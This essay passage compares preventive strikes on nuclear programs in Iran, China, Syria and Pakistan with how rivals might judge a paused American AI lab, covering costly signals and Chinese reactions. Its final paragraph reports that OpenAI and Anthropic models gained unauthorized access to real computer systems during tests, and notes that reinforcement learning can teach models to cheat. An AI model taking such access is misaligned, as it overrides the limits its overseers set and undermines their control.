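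American intelligence agencies did not notice when Iran halted its nuclear weapons program in the fall of 2003. In 2005 they still assessed that Iran sought nuclear weapons, and they repeated much the same judgment in a draft estimate in June 2007. *CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton, 2013), a case study written for the CIA, describes how analysts then received new information and spent months checking whether Iran had planted it. In November they concluded with high confidence that Iran had halted the program. They also judged, with somewhat less confidence, that Iran was at least keeping open the option of building a weapon.

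A footnote limited the finding by defining "nuclear weapons program" as weapons design and secret enrichment, excluding the enrichment that Iran had declared. Yet how soon Iran could have a bomb depended on fuel, and the analysts had not changed their view of when Iran would have enough. Iran might have enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb by 2009 at the earliest and possibly not until 2015, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran’s nuclear ambitions on hold, U.S. agencies conclude*.

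President Bush published the main findings in December 2007, partly because he expected them to leak. Almost everyone focused on the first sentence, about the halt. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, declared a great victory, and by Bush's account support for new sanctions faded in Europe, Russia and China. In his memoir, quoted in Common Dreams' *Warmonger* (2010), Bush complained that the estimate "tied my hands on the military side". He asked how he could have explained bombing a country that his own intelligence agencies said had no active weapons program.

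Few episodes show so directly that a halt people believe in can make an attack less likely. But Bush also doubted that a strike would work and worried about its effect on Iraq, so he might have held back anyway. The estimate restrained him because he would have had to justify a strike to Congress, the public and allies who had read the findings, though it did not persuade him that the danger had passed. Chinese leaders considering sabotage of an American lab would face much less of that pressure, and a Chinese intelligence report that the lab had stopped would probably stay secret.

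Critics of the estimate asked how long American intelligence would need to detect a restart if it had needed four years to detect the halt. The same question would apply to a paused lab. The analysts themselves were not sure they would notice a restart quickly. Henry Kissinger suggested that Iran had stopped because the United States had just invaded two of its neighbors. If he was right, the halt might last only as long as Iran feared an American attack.

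### Sabotage, then an agreement

Iran's enemies used sabotage as well as diplomacy. In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm that made centrifuges at Natanz spin at damaging speeds while operators saw normal readings. It probably wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges. Journalists and researchers widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged it. Iran replaced the machines and later installed many more.

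Assassins also killed several Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012. In November 2020, 17 years after the halt, another attack killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western governments regarded as the head of the old weapons program. Most observers blame Israel. Fakhrizadeh still knew how to resume the work, and a foreign government worried about a paused lab might see its senior researchers the same way.

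In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its enrichment plants in return for relief from sanctions. It could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, keep no more than 300 kilograms and run only about a third of its installed centrifuges. The Obama administration estimated that these limits lengthened the breakout time from two or three months to at least a year.

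Inspectors monitored centrifuges as well as uranium. According to the IAEA (2025), its inspectors had daily access on request to the enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow, and they checked that every centrifuge in storage either stayed there or replaced a broken one. That mattered because a state that can hide centrifuges can enrich uranium somewhere else. Critics, including Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, objected that many of the limits would expire after 10 or 15 years.

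President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018 and restored sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to its limits. The withdrawal showed that one administration cannot bind the next, a problem Patell and Guest identified with American promises about AI. Iran waited a year and then broke the limits step by step. It cut back inspections in early 2021 and began enriching to 60 percent that April, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel. The explosion may have been meant to slow the program, but it also gave Iran a reason to go further.

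### The strikes of June 2025

By May 17, 2025, Iran had 408.6 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Fortune (2025) reported that this was 133.8 kilograms more than in the IAEA's February report. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, has said Iran's later total of 440.9 kilograms could be enough for ten bombs, or one for every 44 kilograms. On that basis, Iran was adding enough uranium for another bomb about once a month.

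American intelligence agencies still did not think Iran was building a bomb. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate on March 25 that they believed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorized the weapons program he suspended in 2003 (Gabbard, 2025, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement for the SSCI As Prepared*). But she also said that Iran's uranium stock was unprecedented for a country without nuclear weapons. Iranians had begun to discuss nuclear weapons openly, which probably encouraged officials who wanted them.

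The halt was also less clear than in 2007. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on Iran, cited a 2024 American assessment which found that Iran had "undertaken activities that better position it to produce a nuclear device", if it chose to.

Inspectors were still in Iran, but they knew less than before. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that Iran had removed all the monitoring equipment installed under the 2015 agreement. The agency had lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making. Iran's deputy foreign minister replied that 493 of the IAEA's 682 inspections had taken place in Iran, according to OPB's *Iranian FM stresses cooperation after watchdog report on rising uranium stockpile* (2025). Both statements can be true, because inspectors could visit Natanz every week and still not know about a workshop making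 centrifuges elsewhere. Just 174 centrifuges would have been enough to turn 60 percent uranium into material for a bomb in under a month.

On June 12 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, but Israel began bombing that day (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

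Netanyahu said Iran had recently taken steps toward weaponization and could have a bomb within a year, perhaps within months. Israel has not published enough evidence for outsiders to check this. Trump said Gabbard was wrong, and on June 22 American bombers struck Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The fighting ended two days later. The attacks are believed to have destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be running, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. The IAEA stopped inspections for safety reasons when the bombing began, and Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites.

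### The war of 2026

In February 2026 the United States and Iran were negotiating over the nuclear program again. Grossi attended talks in Geneva on February 17 and 26 and advised on how to verify a deal, PBS reported. On February 27 the IAEA told its members that it could not verify whether Iran had suspended all enrichment. Satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored some of its uranium enriched to 60 percent. They also showed activity at Natanz and Fordow, but inspectors could not tell what it was for. The IAEA (2026) warned that the longer the stock went unverified, the greater the risk that it could give no assurance about it.

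The United States and Israel attacked the next day. Their first strikes killed Khamenei and other senior officials. The other targets were command posts, air defenses, missile and drone sites and military airfields, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). These targets suggest that the campaign was aimed more at the Iranian government and its armed forces than at its nuclear program, although later strikes hit nuclear facilities.

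American officials gave several reasons for the war. Trump spoke of destroying Iran's missiles and navy, ending its support for armed groups, and preventing it from getting a nuclear weapon. He and Netanyahu also urged Iranians to take over their government. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said Israel was going to attack anyway, and that Iran would then have struck American bases. His account made the war sound preemptive, but the Iranian strikes he described would have been retaliation for an Israeli attack.

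The evidence that Iran was close to having a bomb was weak. On March 4 Trump told congressional leaders that Iran would have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks. *Gabbard Says Iran Did Not Rebuild Nuclear Program After 2025 Strikes* (Hall and Schneid, 2026) reports this claim alongside Gabbard's written testimony of March 18, in which she said that the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment program and that Iran had made no effort to rebuild it. Grossi had said on March 3 that the IAEA had no evidence that Iran was building a bomb.

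Gabbard did not read that passage aloud, saying she was short of time. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that she instead told senators Iran had been "trying to recover" from the damage and still intended to rebuild its enrichment program. The two versions leave very different impressions, though they do not quite contradict each other, because a government can intend to rebuild without having started. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, called Iran an "immediate threat" and cited its missile buildup, according to ABC News. Joe Kent, who had just resigned as head of the National Counterterrorism Center, wrote that Iran posed no imminent threat.

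If the written testimony was right, Iran could not plausibly have built a weapon in two weeks. It would have needed to dig out its uranium, enrich it further in surviving centrifuges, and build a device. The strongest version of Trump's claim relies on the plant at Isfahan, which no inspector had ever seen. If the plant was running and Iran could reach its uranium, neither of which anyone has shown, Iran could perhaps have made weapons-grade material in weeks.

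### The uranium nobody can see

Nine months later, the outside world knows less about Iran's nuclear program than it did before the first strikes. In November 2026 the IAEA still listed 440.9 kilograms of 60 percent uranium, which it has been unable to verify since June 2025, though its guidelines call for a check every month. The agency does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

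Iran says talks on monitoring cannot proceed while Trump threatens to bomb its nuclear sites again. It has also complained to the IAEA about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its program, and asked the agency to keep what it learns confidential. This is the conflict between proof and safety that Coe and Vaynman described, since a public report on where the uranium is would also help an attacker find it. At the agency's board meeting on November 19, the United States and its European allies accused Iran of "stonewalling", as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

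In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). They gave themselves 60 days to work out the rest, but fighting resumed in July after attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz. Higashi (2026), in *An Iran-US deal is still possible*, wrote on December 1 that mediators were still at work. The United States wants a single agreement that includes inspections and disposal of the uranium, while Iran wants to proceed in steps and insists that the uranium stay in the country.

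### Why Iran, and why then

Breakout time poorly explains the timing of the attacks, though it is the obvious explanation for them. In February 2023 a senior Pentagon official put Iran's breakout time at about 12 days, but Israel did not strike until more than two years later. By February 2026 the known enrichment plants were in ruins, so breakout time had almost certainly lengthened, yet the United States and Israel started a much larger war. A short breakout time may have been necessary for the 2025 strikes, but something else must explain their timing.

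The loss of inspections explains the attacks somewhat better. Iran had been telling inspectors less since 2021, and by 2026 they had no access to the bombed sites, so nobody could prove that alarming claims were false. But the attackers did not behave as if more inspection would have satisfied them. Israel began bombing on the day inspectors were due at Isfahan, and the second war started two days after Grossi discussed verification in Geneva.

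Israel genuinely feared Iran, which had fired missiles at it twice in 2024. Iran's hostility helps explain why Israel cared more about Iran's uranium than about Japan's large stock of plutonium. But Iranian leaders had called for Israel's destruction since 1979, so their hostility doesn't explain why Israel attacked in 2025 and not in 2012.

Iran's ability to hit back had changed most. In 2024 Israel crippled Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran had armed partly to deter an Israeli attack, and damaged Iran's air defenses. Syria's government, an Iranian ally, fell that December. Russia, China and North Korea gave Iran little or no help in either war, according to ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). In the invented example of the watcher, attacking is worthwhile when s × q × L is greater than c. Here s is the chance that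 an attack works, q is the chance that the program finishes before the next opportunity to attack, L is the watcher's loss if the program does finish by then, and c is its loss from attacking. Suppose q stays at 0.2 and L stays at 100. If s is 0.5 and c is 20, the watcher holds back. If weaker defenses raise s to 0.7 and weaker allies cut c to 10, it attacks, even though the program is no closer to completion.

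Attackers can also misjudge how much harm retaliation will do. American leaders may have concluded from the 12-day war that Iran could do them little harm. But in 2026 Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz and struck targets across the Gulf, including the Amazon data centers, and oil rose above $100 a barrel.

The leaders' own aims probably mattered too, especially in 2026. Netanyahu had wanted to attack Iran for decades, and Trump was more willing to join him than earlier presidents had been. The first strikes targeted Iran's leadership. In April Trump said he didn't care about the enriched uranium because it was so far underground, which would be odd if the war's main purpose were to prevent a bomb. The best explanation for the 2025 attack is that Iran's uranium stock was growing and the country had become easy to attack, but in 2026 the nuclear program looks more like one justification among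 several.

### What a paused lab would share with Iran

Like Iran, a paused AI lab would have a short breakout time, and probably an even shorter one. Iran would have needed weeks to enrich its uranium and then months to build a weapon. A lab that kept its weights, chips and staff could restart training within days, though it might still need months to finish. Iran's experience suggests that a rival can tolerate such a position for years but may attack once doing so carries little risk.

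Like Iran, the lab would not be fully inspected. But Iran had accepted inspections and then cut them back, which looked like concealment even where it may have been bargaining. No lab has ever been under foreign inspection, so a lab that refused it would not be breaking a promise. But if a lab admitted foreign inspectors during a pause, expelling them later could alarm a rival more than never inviting them.

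A paused American lab would not share Iran's military weakness, since the United States has thousands of nuclear weapons and Iran had none. That is a strong reason to doubt that China would bomb the lab as Israel bombed Natanz. But many labs are poorly defended against spies and hackers. Their situation most resembles Iran's in the decade from 2010, when unknown attackers broke machines and killed scientists while governments denied involvement.

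Iran's fate could also suggest that the threshold of a bomb is the worst place to stop. Its uranium frightened its enemies without protecting it, whereas North Korea went on to build bombs and nobody has attacked it. The lesson applies less well to a lab that stops because it fears its own system, since finishing that system might not protect it. But rival governments that watched Iran stop short and get bombed may be less willing to pause their own AI programs halfway.

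### Was it a pause at all?

One objection to using Iran as a warning against pausing is that Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in 2025 because it was making highly enriched uranium faster than ever, not because it had stopped designing bombs. Enrichment was the slower and harder part of building a bomb. On this view, Iran resembles a lab that announces it will not train its final model but keeps building larger data centers and perfecting its methods on smaller models.

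The order of events supports the objection. While Iran kept to the limits of the 2015 agreement, there was no well-documented attack on its enrichment plants. After the agreement broke down and Iran expanded enrichment, sabotage resumed and open attack followed. The period that most resembles a real pause, with enrichment and weapons design both restrained and inspectors on site, was the safest. It ended because the United States abandoned the agreement, and inspections could not have prevented that.

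The objection works less well for 2026. By Gabbard's written account, Iran was no longer enriching and had made no effort to start again, but the United States and Israel still attacked. Iran had stopped because its plants were in ruins, however, so a voluntary halt would be better evidence of what a country would do if it could enrich. The nuclear argument for the second war rested largely on a stock of uranium left from earlier work, which inspectors had not seen for more than eight months. A paused lab would similarly still have its model weights, which are much easier to hide than uranium.

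## How judgements of intent decided who was attacked

Israel and the United States attacked Iran partly because of what they thought it would do with a bomb. Other countries came just as close to a weapon, or built one, and nobody bombed their facilities. If attackers act on what they believe about a rival's intentions, a pause protects a lab only to the extent that it changes those beliefs. Those beliefs would be about the American government at least as much as the lab.

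### What set the targets apart

Fuhrmann and Kreps tested statistically which nuclear programs drew attacks between 1941 and 2000. They count an attack when a state authorizes force against facilities linked to a weapons program to delay the bomb. They also include attacks that leaders only considered. This gives them more cases, but it means they are partly explaining which programs frighten other governments, not just which governments go through with an attack.

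It mattered most whether the target had a history of violent conflict with the potential attacker and whether it was authoritarian. Past conflict makes leaders fear that a rival would use the bomb against them. Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973. Algeria may also have wanted nuclear weapons, but it had never fought a major war with Israel, and Fuhrmann thinks this is partly why Israel left its plants alone. Authoritarian rule matters because legislatures and courts can restrain a democratic leader, whereas outsiders often cannot see how a dictatorship makes decisions and may expect it to take more risks. Every strike on a country without nuclear weapons hit an authoritarian one, even though democracies such as Australia, Britain, France and India also built such weapons or considered it. A third, less prominent factor is how far the two countries' foreign policy interests diverge.

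Fuhrmann and Kreps also found little evidence that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deterred attacks. That is surprising, because Fuhrmann's case histories include governments that held back for these reasons. Both can be true if leaders weigh these risks only after considering an attack seriously enough for the case to be included in the data. The finding also concerns targets without nuclear weapons, so it is weak evidence about whether China would fear American retaliation.

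In 2020, Fox and colleagues reran the original code on the original data and reproduced Fuhrmann and Kreps's result on violent conflict, a coefficient of 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. The effect is clearly above zero, but its size is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.9 to 4.8. The rerun confirms the calculations but not the choices about which cases to count.

Those choices matter because there are so few cases. Many of the strikes took place during wars, so some of the link between strikes and violent conflict is built in. We know of plans that leaders dropped only where archives have opened or officials have talked, so American deliberations are probably overrepresented. Most democracies that wanted the bomb were friends of the United States, so it is hard to separate the effect of democracy from that of having a powerful friend.

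A later statistical study, described in *Replication Data for: Unfair fights*, found that preventive conflict was most likely when a dominant power faced a weak but rising one. It was less likely between rivals near parity than older theories of power transitions suggested.

By all these measures except diverging interests, an American lab is an unlikely target for China. The United States is a democracy, it has not fought a war with China since the Korean War, and China does not dominate it. But Chinese leaders may find American democracy less reassuring than American scholars do, since it did not prevent the invasion of Iraq or the attacks on Iran.

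### Israel, India and Pakistan

Israel, India and Pakistan each had enemies with a strong motive to attack. Fuhrmann reports that Egypt had plans to destroy Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, during the crisis of 1967, possibly with Soviet help, but Israel struck Egypt's air force first. Libya wanted to bomb Dimona in return for Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak, an Iraqi reactor, and asked Iraq and the Soviet Union to help. Neither was interested, and Libya could not do it alone.

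Pakistan came closer to being attacked. Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, sought to destroy the Pakistani enrichment plant at Kahuta in 1982 and again in 1984, in a joint operation with Israel. She approved a plan, but India called off the raid at the last minute. Her son Rajiv reconsidered the idea in 1986 and 1987. Pakistani officials considered striking India's nuclear installations during the 1984 crisis, so a raid could have put India's own plants at risk. Indian officials also feared that "the international community would condemn us".

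On the statistical measures, Pakistan looked like an ideal target for India because it had fought India three times and had a military dictator. Indian leaders had little doubt that Pakistan was hostile, but they did not attack. Its hostility better explains why they kept returning to the plan than why they didn't carry it out. In 1988 the two governments agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, although neither gave up its nuclear program.

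A country's friendship with the United States could matter more than how close it was to building a bomb. In 1963, when Israel and China were both within about four years of having one, President Kennedy was pressing Israel to let American scientists visit its nuclear site at Dimona, while his advisers studied ways to destroy China's nuclear plants.

### Kennedy, Johnson and the Chinese bomb

One of Kennedy's advisers recalled that the president expected a Chinese nuclear test to be "the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the director of the CIA that Kennedy found the prospect "intolerable". Kennedy wanted to be ready to act unless China agreed to stop. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to reconstruct what his administration did next.

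In April, the Pentagon's military chiefs sent a list of options that included sabotage by Chinese Nationalists from Taiwan, a naval blockade, air strikes on the nuclear plants and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. In their covering memo, they called open force "unrealistic", partly because China might not keep a promise made under duress. They thought an attack would work much better with Soviet cooperation, but they did not expect to get it.

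Kennedy sought that cooperation anyway. In July his envoy Averell Harriman raised the subject in Moscow, but Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wasn't interested. American officials then turned to covert action. In September Bundy met Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president and head of its intelligence service. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) reports that the two men easily agreed to discuss ways of delaying China's program. The CIA and the Pentagon began to study a commando raid.

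Bundy later dismissed all this as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". That is hard to accept, because the documents include requests for contingency plans. Historians still disagree about whether Kennedy meant Harriman to propose military action. Kennedy also liked to think aloud, and once mused about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy the plants.

While Kennedy's advisers looked for ways to attack, Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department, asked how much harm a Chinese bomb would do. He concluded, in a study of more than 200 pages and a shorter version that October, that it would do less than the White House feared. American forces could devastate China, but China could not do the same to the United States. He thought China's leaders were cautious and wanted the bomb mainly to deter an attack on their own territory. The test would give them prestige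 and might draw some neighbors closer to Beijing, but it would not change the balance of power.

In April 1964 Robert Johnson completed a second study, on the attack itself. He considered four methods:

- American bombers would need many sorties and still might not destroy the targets completely.
- Taiwan's air force was too weak, and the United States could not convincingly hide its help.
- Agents inside China could sabotage the plants, but the United States had no suitable agents there.
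- A team of 100 saboteurs from Taiwan could do great damage to a plant without destroying it.

Even a successful attack would set China back only four or five years, and China would probably rebuild underground. The United States might not know about every plant, and China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Johnson thought the threat was too small to justify these risks, except perhaps as part of a response to major Chinese aggression.

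Bundy complained that a summary of Johnson's work "defused the issue too much". George Rathjens, an arms control official, later objected that losing two or three large cities would hurt the United States far more than China. He also thought Johnson had undervalued the effect of destroying China's program on other countries tempted to build a bomb. These are fair objections to calling the danger small, but they don't resolve Johnson's doubts about whether an attack would work.

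In August 1964 satellite photographs showed a tower and instruments at Lop Nur in western China, and intelligence analysts concluded that the test site could be ready within two months. On September 15 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided it was better to let China test than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and Johnson agreed the same day. China exploded its first nuclear bomb on October 16.

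American officials had become less willing to attack as China came closer to having a bomb. They had also misjudged how close it was. They assumed China would use plutonium, and in August the CIA estimated that the test would come after the end of the year because it believed China did not have enough plutonium. But China used uranium from a plant at Lanzhou that the Americans thought was behind schedule.

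### How much a leader's beliefs explain

The political scientist Rachel Whitlark attributes the change to the presidents themselves. Her theory, as Volpe (2018) describes it in *Article Review 91*, is that leaders come to office with a settled view of nuclear weapons. Pessimists expect new arsenals to cause accidents, wars and further proliferation, while optimists expect the danger of nuclear war to make everyone careful. A leader leaves military options unexamined only if he is an optimist in general and also thinks he can deter this particular adversary once it has the bomb.

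Kennedy had worried about proliferation for years and doubted that anyone could deter Mao. Whitlark classes Johnson as a "weak optimist" who did not feel threatened enough to accept the consequences of an attack. In a 2021 book she extended the argument to other American presidents and several Israeli prime ministers, according to Georgia Tech, where she teaches.

Volpe admires the theory but doubts parts of the evidence. Johnson later championed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is odd for an optimist about proliferation. He didn't need to order studies of an attack because Kennedy already had, and Johnson may have read them and decided it was too late. After the test, a committee he appointed considered force again. Optimism is also rare among American officials, so it can hardly explain why preventive attacks are rare. Several senior officials under the first President Bush were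 notable pessimists, yet they ruled out force against North Korea to protect their diplomacy.

On September 15 Johnson also approved an approach to Moscow about joint measures, which might include "preventive military action", so he was at least willing to explore an attack with a partner. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Bundy that a Chinese bomb had no importance for either of their countries. Johnson was also weeks from an election in which he was running as the candidate of peace, and he wanted to keep China out of the war in Vietnam. Kennedy died before he had to make the final choice, so nobody knows whether he would have remained as alarmed under the same pressures.

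The milder forecast of Chinese behavior proved more accurate. Burr and Richelson conclude that the bomb did not lead China to attack its neighbors on the scale some had feared, and that a raid would almost certainly have done more harm than good. Research that Fuhrmann cites found that, in more than 200 military threats between 1918 and 2001, states with nuclear weapons were no better at blackmail than states without them. There is no similar record for advanced AI, so a Chinese official making a case like Robert Johnson's would have to argue from analogy. A pause might help by giving such an official time to be heard.

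### One reactor, two judgements

In 2007 Israel and the United States looked at largely the same evidence about a secret reactor in Syria and reached different decisions. Meir Dagan, the head of Mossad, briefed the White House on the reactor that April, according to Brookings.

Michael Hayden, the director of the CIA, had high confidence that Syria and North Korea had cooperated on a reactor, medium confidence that North Korea had built it, and low confidence that it belonged to a weapons program, because no one had found a plant for extracting plutonium. According to an account on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2011), Hayden deliberately stressed the last point because he thought the intelligence was too weak to justify a strike. Vice President Dick Cheney was the "lone voice" in favor of one.

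President Bush told Ehud Olmert, Israel's prime minister, that he could not justify an attack "unless my intelligence agencies stand up and say it's a weapons program", according to the Council on Foreign Relations. He also expected Israel to show restraint and planned to send his secretary of state to Jerusalem, the Hudson Institute reports, but Israel bombed the reactor.

The two governments also disagreed about what would follow a strike. Hayden's analysts expected Bashar al-Assad, Syria's president, to respond with all-out war, while Dagan expected him to do nothing. Hayden later told Ynet that Dagan had been right. Bush also worried that bombing a country without warning or a public justification would produce "severe blowback", as he wrote in his memoir.

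Israel's strike did not settle what the reactor was for. In April 2008 American officials told The Washington Times (2008) that evidence of a mature weapons program was still "in short supply". Inspectors learned little more about what had been there, according to NTI's *Al-Kibar (Nuclear)*. Whitlark's table lists Bush as a president who did not consider force against Syria. That may be defensible under her definition, which requires a leader to set planning in motion, but his advisers clearly argued about using force.

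Bush gave the intelligence as his reason, but the two governments could also have disagreed because they had different stakes. Suppose both saw a 50 percent chance that the reactor was for weapons, and a 90 percent chance that a strike would stop it. If a Syrian bomb would do Israel 100 units of harm and a strike would do it 20, a strike is worthwhile because it prevents an expected 45. If a bomb and a strike would each do the United States 20 units of harm, a strike is not worthwhile, because it prevents an expected 9, or 18 with proof of a weapons program. With these invented numbers, Israel needed much less proof than the United States did, and better evidence would not have changed the American answer.

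Like a reactor without a plutonium plant, a large AI model can have both civilian and military uses. A foreign government might be certain that a lab had built the model and still not know how it would be used. The government with the most to lose would be the least likely to wait for that information before attacking.

### How a state could show restraint

Patell and Guest use "restraint" to mean a credible promise not to use a lead in AI to threaten a rival's survival. A lab's pause differs because it delays the capability without limiting what the government would do with it later. If the lab could restart, a rival would care about both the delay and how the government would use the capability.

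One approach is *costly signals*, which are actions that convey a government's intentions or change its incentives because they are costly. Patell and Guest divide them into four kinds by when the cost is incurred and whether later behavior affects it. The examples below adapt their scheme to a paused lab.

| Kind of signal | When the government pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | The president publicly promises not to use the lab's models against China's sovereignty |
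| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | The government compensates the lab for withholding a finished model |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | The government agrees to fund monitoring every year |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers some of the cost if it keeps its promise | The government puts money in the hands of a third country |

Sunk costs work badly as a signal of restraint here because an aggressive government gains more from preventing an attack than a restrained one does. Suppose that a decisive lead is worth 100 to an aggressive American government, which would use it to dominate others, and 20 to a restrained one. A preventive attack would end the project, and a costly signal would prevent the attack. If the signal costs 10, both governments send it, so a rival learns nothing. If it costs 30, only the aggressive government sends it. Installment costs fail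 in a similar way.

A penalty for breaking the promise can work better, but in this example it must exceed 100 to stop the aggressive government. Public promises probably carry too small a penalty, because American voters might not punish a president for deceiving a foreign adversary, and other countries might have little leverage over a state with a decisive lead.

Patell and Guest find reducible costs more promising because governments could raise them as high as necessary. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. If the United States were strong enough to dominate its rivals, it might also be able to take the chips back, but it would then have to deal with the rival and the host at the same time.

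The other approach is a *foreclosure guarantee*, which makes the feared action impossible or nearly so. Developers might build AI systems that lack dangerous military abilities, or that refuse to use them even when the government asks. Engineers might also build "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. Such a guarantee would completely reassure rivals if they were sure it worked, but nobody knows how to make one. Users often get models to do things that developers tried to prevent. Ordinary research by AI can lead to weapons even if the AI refuses to design them. Models also help build their successors, so each generation would have to pass the guarantee on. Making it permanent could prevent developers from correcting a model with faulty goals.

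Some less ambitious steps are available now. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could require consultation before a first strike and tighten the rules that let presidents delay reporting covert action. Each step is weak alone, and some could alarm the countries they are meant to calm. For example, those countries might take new rules for secret AI weapons as a sign that the weapons were nearly ready.

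A unilateral pause mostly imposes sunk and installment costs, such as lost sales and idle equipment, so by Patell and Guest's reasoning it would reveal little about how Washington would use the finished system. The pause could still reassure China if it lasted long enough for Chinese labs to catch up, because American leaders would then have no decisive lead, whatever their intentions.

### Whether a lab's pause says anything about Washington

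A pause is also weaker evidence of the government's intent when a company makes the decision. The lab's managers may fear their own system while the Pentagon wants to use it. The US government can benefit from a lab's work without owning it. Patell and Guest point to military awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million.

In June 2026, the Commerce Department showed the government's power over the labs by using export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. A Chinese analyst could conclude that no important American lab acts without Washington's consent, and so treat a pause that Washington tolerated as evidence about national policy. The analyst could also conclude that a government able to force a lab to withdraw its models could later order a paused lab to resume work.

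The second conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the June order restricted access to finished models and did not make Anthropic train anything. Forcing researchers to build a system they consider dangerous would be much harder than blocking a product. But the order may have made voluntary pauses harder to interpret, because a model that disappears from public view could be unsafe, restricted by the government or reserved for government use.

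Washington could make a private pause more informative by endorsing it and promising not to order a restart, though a later president could reverse that promise. If the government stayed silent or criticized the lab for stopping, Beijing would learn about the lab's managers but very little about the people who command American forces.

### How Beijing read the calls to slow down

China's public response to the pacing proposals of September 2026 gives some idea of how it might react to a pause. Two days after Amodei published his essay, a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, about the essay's claim that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American security. Guo said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper sound global governance of AI, and called for open and inclusive development. Because the question was about Amodei's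 view of China, Guo's reply did not reject slower development.

In state media, Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) went further and attributed the calls to a desire for market dominance. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the newspaper that the leading companies wanted to turn a short-term technical lead into lasting barriers for others. Liu Dian of Fudan University expected safety tests and audits to slow smaller competitors more than the leaders, who could afford them. Liang Huaixin, a national security researcher, saw the calls as an attempt to preserve American technological hegemony.

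The newspaper's main evidence was the companies' behavior. Anthropic was preparing to raise about $100 billion on the stock market, had signed huge contracts for computing power, and had not slowed its work. OpenAI had endorsed a slowdown days after releasing GPT-6 Astra. The article also quoted David Sacks, a former White House official, who called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by companies to shape rules in their own favor.

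Amodei's essay made that reading easier. He wrote that coordinated pacing was possible "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". According to Global Times, he also supported continued controls on exports of advanced chips to China and stronger measures against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a rival's model. He wanted China to accept similar limits on its pace of development. These positions are consistent if one believes that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, but to a Chinese official they amount to a request that China slow down and stay behind.

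Amodei may have had little choice about the wording. An American audience worried about China was unlikely to support slower development unless he promised to protect the lead.

None of the Chinese analysts in the article suggested that American labs were close to a decisive capability or that China should act before they resumed work. They treated the warnings as a business tactic. If Chinese leaders took the same view, an announcement that a lab had paused would probably not frighten or reassure them much. But the article is a narrow sample. Global Times is a state newspaper, the analysts all agreed, and Chinese intelligence agencies may tell their leaders something different.

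Some prominent Chinese scientists have shared the concerns behind the American proposals. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin joined Yoshua Bengio in a statement that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. This suggests that some people in China would understand why a lab stopped for this reason, although the statement came long before the pacing proposals and does not show what its Chinese signatories would think of a pause by an American company. A real halt would also remove the skeptics' best evidence, that the companies calling for a slowdown had not slowed down.

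## What rivals could see of an AI pause

When Global Times accused American AI companies of calling for a slowdown without slowing down, two of them had recently paused part of their training. An outsider could easily have missed the pauses, because they were short, much of the companies' work continued, and the companies gave few details until late in the pauses or afterward.

### The pauses of summer 2026

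In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. Both companies then stopped some *reinforcement learning*, a stage after pretraining in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward the attempts that score well. This training gives models many of their practical skills but can teach them to cheat.

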